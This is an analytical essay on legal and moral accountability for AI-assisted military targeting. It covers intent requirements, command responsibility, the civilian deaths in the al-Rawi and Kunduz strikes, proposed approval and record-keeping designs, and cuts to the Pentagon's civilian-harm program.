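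To convict one of them directly of a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the accused carried out, ordered or knowingly assisted the attack, that the attack struck civilians or a protected place or did excessive harm to them, and that the accused had the required state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, an attacker must have meant to direct the attack at civilians or protected places, or have known that the harm would be clearly excessive. Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully", which, according to the Red Cross's commentary, includes recklessness (seeing a danger and accepting it) but not ordinary carelessness.

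The United States has joined neither treaty. Its War Crimes Act covers the intentional killing of people who take no part in the fighting and excludes deaths incidental to a lawful attack. The commander in the example honestly believed he was attacking a rocket store, so he did not intend to kill patients. His position would be worse if an officer had told him that ambulances stopped there every day and he had approved the strike anyway.

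Command responsibility might seem to solve the problem, because it can reach a commander who only "should have known". It has four main elements:

- the accused had effective control over certain subordinates;
- those subordinates committed a crime or were about to;
- the accused knew or should have known this;
- the accused failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crime or to punish it.

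(The International Criminal Court also requires that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. Some other tribunals have required that the commander had information pointing to the crime.)

Command responsibility does not apply here because no subordinate committed a war crime. The analyst was careless, but carelessness is not a war crime, and software cannot commit one. The rule would apply if analysts had been deliberately labelling clinics as rocket stores and the commander had ignored complaints about it. It mainly covers commanders who fail to control other people, whereas this commander approved the strike himself.

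American military law also has offences that require no intent to harm civilians. Service members commit dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty they knew or should have known about. Involuntary manslaughter and negligent homicide can cover careless killing. If the army in the example had the same law, and its orders required analysts to open the latest picture, the analyst could be guilty of dereliction even without knowing about the clinic.

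| Person | Relied on | What could make the person or company liable |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The vendor's accuracy figure | Skipping a required check, or knowingly passing on a false label |
| Lawyer | The analyst's report | Knowingly helping an unlawful attack, or neglecting a duty to review the file |
| Commander | The lawyer's advice | Knowing about the clinic, ignoring a clear warning, or neglecting a duty to verify |
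| Vendor | The army's analysts | Hiding known faults, or knowingly helping a criminal attack |

Lawyers who give honest advice on the facts in front of them face little risk of criminal liability, even if those facts turn out to be false. They can be guilty if they knowingly help with a crime. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, who had headed the legal department of the German armed forces, for his part in drafting criminal orders. A judge advocate can also face discipline from a state bar. Legal advice may help a commander show good faith if he told the lawyer everything relevant.

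Command responsibility does not fit the vendor, which is outside the chain of command and controls none of the soldiers. Civil claims against it in American courts are difficult too. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A vendor that had hidden the software's poor record with clinics would lose that protection.

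Whether someone was negligent depends a good deal on whether they could reasonably rely on the others. A lawyer and a commander can usually assume that an analyst has done the normal checks. That assumption becomes hard to defend if everyone in the headquarters knows that analysts get 30 seconds per label. In that case, an investigator should ask who set that time limit.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

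In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this general difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, blaming only the person at the top may punish someone who knew little about it, while blaming the organisation holds no individual responsible. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed and could have known. In the clinic example, this would mean four judgements of different severity.

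Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody may fight a war unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that using sufficiently autonomous weapons is wrong, because nobody could fairly answer for a weapon that selected and attacked the wrong people on its own. The programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, the commander's order did not determine which target it selected, and the machine cannot suffer punishment.

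A commander who launches a weapon whose choices nobody could predict can arguably answer for taking that risk, though Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more the weapon decides for itself. The strength of his objection depends on what the commander could foresee. In the earlier example, a drone searching a road had a 26 percent chance of attacking at least one wrong truck. A commander who knew that figure and launched the drone made a decision that others can judge. If testers had wrongly told the commander that the chance was close to zero, the testers would deserve more of the blame.

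Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has nearly the opposite worry. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines accidents involving automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's makers and its reputation. The analyst with 30 seconds per label could easily be blamed in this way.

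Sparrow's fear that nobody can fairly be blamed and Elish's fear that someone will be blamed unfairly could both come true after the same strike. The commander might escape blame because he relied on others, while the analyst loses her job for missing one label among hundreds.

Defenders of the existing system reply that AI doesn't remove anyone's legal responsibility. The commander who approved the attack remains answerable for it, and the American presidential memorandum of June 2026 places accountability for AI within the chain of command. A superior can reprimand or remove a commander without proving a crime. The state is also responsible under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which makes a country answerable for everything members of its armed forces do. The country may owe compensation if they break the rules, even if nobody has identified or convicted a particular soldier.

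This reply is right about formal responsibility, but victims may get very little from it. An attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake may not have violated the law of war, and then the state owes nothing. The main American law on compensating foreigners for harm by US forces excludes combat, so payments to the families of people killed in airstrikes are usually voluntary.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

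On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), said machine learning had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

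The monitoring group Airwars investigated his death with the British newspaper *The Independent*. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) suggests that his may be the first death in an AI-assisted strike to be acknowledged by any armed force. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the US military judged in late 2024 that it was "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, and in July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed one death.

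A CENTCOM spokesperson told the journalists that an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI at any point in choosing the target. The spokesperson also said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. If CENTCOM cannot match the strike to Moore's statement, the investigation's finding is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target, so the investigators may have found no sign of AI because they did not look for one.

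CENTCOM did not say it was unable to tell who approved the strike. The commander's name may be recorded even if the software's role is not, although the public does not have the name either. Proof that software found the car would not show that it caused al-Rawi's death. The car may have been a lawful target, and the mistake may have been that nobody saw the man beside it, or that someone saw him and accepted the risk. An investigator would need to know what the software did, such as detecting the car, identifying its owner or estimating how many people were nearby.

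The intelligence agency that produces Maven's image-recognition models now puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence, according to Airwars. The notice could help investigators if it stays attached when staff copy the intelligence into a target file.

Better records would also help to settle the wider dispute over whether Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that it did either. The number and type of strikes also changed over the years, so a rise in deaths after Maven's introduction does not show that Maven caused it. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and how.

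In January 2025 an Air Force general signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family that did not mention how he had died. Al-Rawi's brother told Airwars that the family had received no payment from the US military, and CENTCOM declined to comment on that.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

Far more is public about the American attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in the country, ordered an investigation, according to CENTCOM. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) records that Major General William Hickman delivered his findings on 11 November and that Campbell acted on them ten days later. The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses, according to The Intercept (2016).

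The Taliban had overrun the city, and American special forces had been fighting there beside Afghan troops for four days. Their ground commander wanted a gunship to attack a building that insurgents had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. He could not see either building. He authorised the strike as self-defence, so he did not need a general's approval. Investigators later called the strike "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist", according to PBS.

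The gunship's crew had taken off more than an hour early to help the troops, without loading the list of protected sites. They could have received the coordinates by radio in flight, but the radio malfunctioned, Newsweek Pakistan reports. Someone then fired a missile at the aircraft, and the crew took evasive action. From their new position, the coordinates for the intended building pointed to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that fitted the verbal description and settled on the hospital, although nobody was shooting from it.

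The headquarters above the ground commander and the crew, a special operations command at Bagram air base, failed to match the hospital's coordinates with its no-strike list. Hospital staff phoned an officer at Bagram about 12 minutes after the firing began, according to a statement by Campbell that November. The gunship kept firing for about 17 more minutes. Bangor Daily News (2016) reports that the warning had to pass through "multiple echelons of command" before it reached the ground commander. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reports that 14 of the 42 dead were its staff.

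The military disciplined 16 people, including a two-star general, the gunship's crew and members of the special forces. It suspended or removed 12 from command and reprimanded four, according to the news report *US general* (2016). Eckel (2016) reports in *USA* that none faced a court-martial. The Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry. The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, including $6,000 to relatives of the dead.

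The military concluded that some of its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM said this was not a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts", because nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

The length of the approval chain does not explain this outcome, because one officer on the ground authorised the strike and the investigators could establish who had done what. A pilot who made the same mistake alone would not have intended to hit a hospital either. If ten officials had knowingly approved an attack on a working hospital, all ten could have faced prosecution.

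The decision not to call the attack a war crime rests mainly on the requirement of intent. That requirement does not quite settle the question, because the word "typically" allows exceptions and some lawyers think that recklessness is enough. A prosecutor could at least have asked whether it was reckless to keep firing for half an hour at a building from which nobody was shooting.

Lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, do not require intent, so a lack of intent does not explain why nobody faced them. Commanders decided at the time whether to bring such charges, and they chose administrative penalties. For offences committed since 28 December 2023, independent military prosecutors decide whether to bring manslaughter charges, though not charges of simple dereliction. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike.

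The number of people involved may have mattered here, because each had a partial excuse. The crew had no list and a broken radio, the ground commander could not see the target, and the headquarters received the coordinates only shortly before the firing began. A prosecutor must prove one person's negligence, which is harder when it took several people's mistakes to cause the disaster. But only one of them had the power to approve the strike, so this difficulty can arise even without multiple approvers.

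## Ways to keep approval both quick and accountable

At Kunduz, the hospital's warning reached the ground commander too slowly, and investigators later had to interview dozens of witnesses to work out who had done what. An armed force that wants to decide faster and make responsibility easier to trace can keep the same people in the chain but change how they work together. It can make more of the decision beforehand, have staff check a target in parallel, record what each person knew, and decide in advance what happens when someone objects or fails to reply.

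### Limits and triggers set beforehand

Approval is quickest when a superior has delegated it in advance. In the rocket workshop example, the colonel may attack without asking anyone if staff expect no civilian deaths. If the strike goes wrong, the superior is accountable for setting that limit and the colonel for how he applied it. But false information in the file can make a bad strike appear to fall within the limit. US commanders have delegated attacks this way for decades, so this is the best tested of these designs.

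Software can apply limits too. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells, can fire after a person approves, while a person watches, or with nobody involved. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the argument that people still decide even in the last case, because engineers wrote the rules for recognising a threat. DiNapoli, a US Army judge advocate, wants the Pentagon to require "meaningful human control" wherever it uses AI in targeting. The requirement would cover programs that only nominate targets, which the directive on autonomous weapons does not.

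DiNapoli would ask whether people can understand and shape what a system does, rather than whether a human is "in the loop", because the answer to the second question depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only supervises it if it covers just speed and distance. People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another. A father can let his own daughter walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but he may need to hold the neighbour's child by the hand. Similarly, a thoroughly tested program would need fewer checks at the moment of attack, when time is shortest.

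Testing and review catch different errors. Tests may show that a drone rarely mistakes cranes for launchers, but they cannot reveal that a school bus has just broken down beside a launcher. DiNapoli acknowledges that the International Committee of the Red Cross is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects its target. He offers no way to calculate how much testing would justify dropping a review.

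Another way to save time is to send only doubtful cases for further approval. Rank is a crude guide to which cases are doubtful, since a general who reads the colonel's file may know no more than the colonel. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule for some strikes that AI recommends. A second person would have to agree if the expected civilian harm exceeded a set level, or if the recommendation came from a coalition partner. Each unit would decide beforehand who that person would be and how much delay to allow. Staff would also flag a target if the model's training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if someone had recently updated the model. The flag would not stop the strike, but it would require more documentation and could lead to a review afterwards.

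If few cases meet the conditions for flagging, the rest are not delayed. But the proposal concerns Australian officers who use a partner's software, so staff might have to flag almost every target and would soon stop paying attention to the flags. A trigger based on the model's confidence would also be weak, because a model can label a clinic a rocket store with 94 percent confidence.

The age of the evidence may be a better trigger for review. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) cites a former defence official who thought the school in Minab had probably been on US target lists for years. A rule that sent every building unchecked for two years back to an analyst might have caught that mistake, if the analyst had looked at a new picture as well as the old file. US forces have long used forecast deaths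 to decide which cases go to higher authority, whereas the Australian flags are only suggestions for units to try.

### Checking at the same time

Suppose an intelligence analyst needs 6 minutes to check that the workshop makes rockets, a weapons specialist needs 10 minutes to estimate civilian harm, and a judge advocate needs 4 minutes to give an opinion. The colonel then takes 3 minutes to decide. If they work one after another, the process takes 23 minutes. If the three reviewers start together, it takes 13 minutes, 10 for the slowest review and 3 for the colonel's decision.

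Parallel review saves less time when one reviewer needs another's findings. The judge advocate can hardly assess proportionality without an estimate of civilian harm, and the specialist may not know which buildings to study until the analyst has confirmed the target.

| Order of work | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 6 + 10 + 4 + 3 | 23 |
| All three reviewers together | 10 + 3 | 13 |
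| Judge advocate waits for the harm estimate | 10 + 4 + 3 | 17 |
| Specialist also waits for the analyst | 6 + 10 + 4 + 3 | 23 |

If the judge advocate starts at once anyway, the opinion may rest on an assumption that the specialist later disproves. For example, the specialist might notice ambulances outside the workshop in the ninth minute, five minutes after the judge advocate called the strike lawful. A one-minute conversation before the colonel decides could catch the problem and would bring the total to 14 minutes. The Baghdad task force with the table tennis paddles had everyone in one room, which made such conversations easy.

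Parallel review can also waste work. If the analyst rejects three targets in ten and the others reject none, sequential review takes an average of 15.8 minutes of staff time per target (6 + 0.7 × 14), because nobody else examines the rejected ones. Parallel review takes up to 20 minutes. In a headquarters with a backlog, the extra work could add more waiting time than parallel review saves.

AI could help review attacks without delaying approval. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, proposes using it as a "red team" that looks for reasons why a plan is wrong. It would test each recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, find relevant precedents, and warn of trouble with allies. Summers thinks Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while using AI at full speed, so they should redesign oversight before they lose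 it. He also wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements people must continue to make.

If this program finished within 10 minutes, the colonel could still decide after 13 minutes, but would have to read the program's list of objections in the same 3 minutes as everything else. A colonel will soon ignore the program if it lists objections to every strike, and may become careless if it rarely lists any. Summers accepts that questioning a machine can use up the time it saves and that people defer to sophisticated systems, and he treats these as problems the design must address.

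That seems a fair answer to delay, but less so to shared errors. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on the same models removes the differences of view that would expose a mistake. A red-team program would need its own sources, or it would also misidentify the clinic as a rocket store.

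### One approver and a record of the decision

American strike cells already give the decision to one officer. Other people still have their duties, but the approver cannot claim that the group decided. To judge the decision later, an investigator also needs to know what that officer saw. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, points to the Pentagon's statement that it could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes in Iraq in 2024.

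The following record is for an invented strike on the village clinic:

| Entry | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Rocket store, 94 percent confidence, third of 60 targets | Whether software nominated the building |
| Model version | Updated nine days earlier | Whether other strikes used the same faulty version |
| Data and their age | Satellite picture, 11 months old | Whether newer evidence would have shown a clinic |
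| Advice | Lawful if the building stores rockets | What the lawyer took for granted |
| Approver | The colonel, under a limit of no expected deaths | Who decided, and with what authority |
| Time spent | 4 minutes, picture not opened | Whether the colonel looked at the evidence |
| Dissent | Analyst asked for a new picture, colonel refused | Whether a warning reached the colonel, and why it failed |

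DiNapoli gives an example of how such details affect responsibility. A commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, but it kills a civilian. If many men there wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible for the poor description. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If it could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained its operators may be to blame. DiNapoli argues that meaningful human control ensures accountability, but concedes that tracing responsibility may be hard in practice and has to start from good records.

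Software could fill in most of the entries, since approvals in Maven already pass through the system. The colonel would have to add a reason, which might take half a minute. Under the Australian proposal, the operator and commander create part of the record aloud before approval. The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each one. Unlike a form completed after the strike, this lets the commander hear the weak points before deciding.

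The main danger is that these steps become a formality. A colonel who approves ten strikes an hour may choose "intelligence reviewed" from a menu every time, and a commander can repeat four items aloud without thinking about any of them. Even an accurate log of time spent would not show whether they were paying attention, as the circuit-board experiment suggested. Staff may also stop writing down their doubts if they expect a prosecutor to read them.

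Armed forces could test whether approvers check targets properly by slipping known false targets into exercises and counting how many they reject. They could also compare a sample of written reasons with the material each approver had opened. If nobody reads the records, approvers have little reason to take them seriously. Pending US legislation would require records for autonomous weapons, but those records would not necessarily explain why a person approved a target that Maven recommended.

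### When a lawyer objects or nobody answers

The legal adviser who opposed the strike on the Afghan convoy had no power to stop it. A formal right of appeal would let an adviser take such a disagreement to a higher commander with a separate legal adviser. The strike would wait for an answer unless the first commander recorded why waiting would endanger lives. If, hypothetically, advisers appealed 2 strikes in 100 and each appeal took 20 minutes, the average delay would be 24 seconds per strike. But the whole delay would fall on the two contested strikes, whose targets might escape.

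A bigger problem is that lawyers might not use the right. They depend on their commander's trust, and appealing reveals the dispute to that commander's superior. The firing of the military's top lawyers, which The Intercept (2026) counts among the Pentagon's cuts to measures that protect civilians, may have made junior lawyers even warier. Public accounts of American strike cells do not describe a formal right to suspend a strike in this way. In coalitions, red card holders have used a stronger power, the veto.

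The Australian article suggests a way to bring out doubts without open defiance. The legal officer goes through five questions with the commander, including whether there is evidence for the target apart from the AI's. The last is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" In the article's main scenario, however, the commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the lawyer has 30 of them. That leaves six seconds per question, which is enough to confirm work someone did earlier but not to investigate anything.

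Requests can also go unanswered. The Australian rule includes a maximum delay for the second approver, so a unit must decide what happens when that time runs out. If it may then attack, attacks will go ahead without a second approval whenever the second approver is busy, which is probably when mistakes are most likely. Treating silence as a refusal avoids this and prevents anyone from later claiming that they assumed approval.

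Some valid targets escape as a result, and an enemy who jams the radio can prevent attacks. Commanders can reduce these problems by delegating authority over a few urgent types of target beforehand. The directive on autonomous weapons already applies a similar default to machines that run out of time or leave their area. By contrast, a Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, fires unless its crew stop it.

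| Design | Speed | Errors | Responsibility | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation with fixed limits | No wait for a superior | A false file can bring a bad strike within the limits | Superior for the limits, subordinate for the strike | Common in operations |
| Referral by risk or uncertainty | Delays only the referred cases | Catches more if the second approver has other sources | Shared with the second approver | Forecast deaths in operations, AI flags only on paper |
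| Parallel review | As slow as the slowest reviewer | One reviewer may miss another's findings | Each reviewer for one check, commander for the strike | Baghdad task force |
| One approver with recorded reasons | Adds perhaps half a minute | Helps mainly with later strikes | Clearest of the six | Single approvers in operations, full AI records only on paper |
| Lawyer's appeal | Delays contested cases | Works only if lawyers speak up | Higher commander takes over the decision | Allied vetoes in operations, formal US appeal only on paper |
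| No answer, no attack | Some targets escape | Stops attacks that nobody approved | Silence is no excuse | Usual for strikes that need approval |

### Slowing the software down

All these designs accept the pace of AI targeting and try to make approval fit it. Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have rules and guarantees in place. Systems would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and work at a speed and scale that their users can mentally keep up with. It argues that the law requires attackers to foresee the effects of their methods, and that they cannot do so with software that nobody has tested properly. This challenges DiNapoli's plan, which relies on testing to replace some control during an attack.

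Some evidence supports limiting the pace of approval. Gupta describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which a 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI. The account is second-hand, and the participants were not choosing targets. Armed forces have put more effort into testing speed. Britain tried out a prototype called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as cutting the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

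A moratorium would add more delay than any of the other proposals, because staff would have to go back to finding and ranking targets by hand. Adversaries might not join it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a person at the decision step limits the pace of the whole process, so an enemy without one can act much faster. The article is mainly about cyber defence, where it says automation is easier to justify than in lethal attacks. It also raises the concern that human review is already becoming nominal.

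A moratorium would not prevent mistakes like those at Kunduz and Kabul either, since there is no public evidence that AI chose those targets. It is easier to justify for tools that produce far more targets than staff can check than for a program that gives an analyst a newer picture. It would also be hard to define, because a commander who approves a target that Maven ranked first could say they based the decision on the intelligence.

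### Learning from earlier strikes

Commanders need to know which strikes went wrong before they can set sensible triggers for referring a target to a second approver. If they want to refer targets with old images, for example, someone has to compare the age of the images used in past strikes with what happened on the ground. A decision record includes the age of the images but not the outcome, because it ends before anyone has counted the deaths.

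The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm set 11 objectives to meet by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May that the department had mostly completed seven of them by February 2025 and partly completed the rest. By the deadline, it had fully met none. Some of the causes were ordinary, such as slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to settle each office's responsibilities.

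In February 2025 two senior officials proposed closing or shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Much of the work stopped, although Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026. The Army ended funding for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to start on 1 October 2025. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialist staff left or moved to other jobs. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

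The Army also stopped paying for instructors at its red-team school, which had reopened in 2023. The plan called for red teams to help prevent mistaken identification, sometimes as a deliberate step in the targeting process. The Pentagon had therefore started training people to do much the same job that Summers would give to software.

The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with a civilian casualty policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. At a House hearing two days later, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the programme seemed to be "gutted".

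Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office, but says many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down the damage. If these critics are right, the losses were probably worse than the report suggests.

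The Pentagon has turned to AI for some of its civilian-harm work. Central Command's civilian-harm staff fell from ten to one during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* said that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection". That could be true before a strike if the software shows where schools are, but it is less plausible afterwards, when someone has to receive and check reports of deaths. The Intercept reported in July that when Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which covers Latin America, it found that the command had no way to handle such reports.

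Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that the programme might be partly restored (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). The DoD Inspector General had meanwhile opened an evaluation of how Southern Command chooses and approves its targets.
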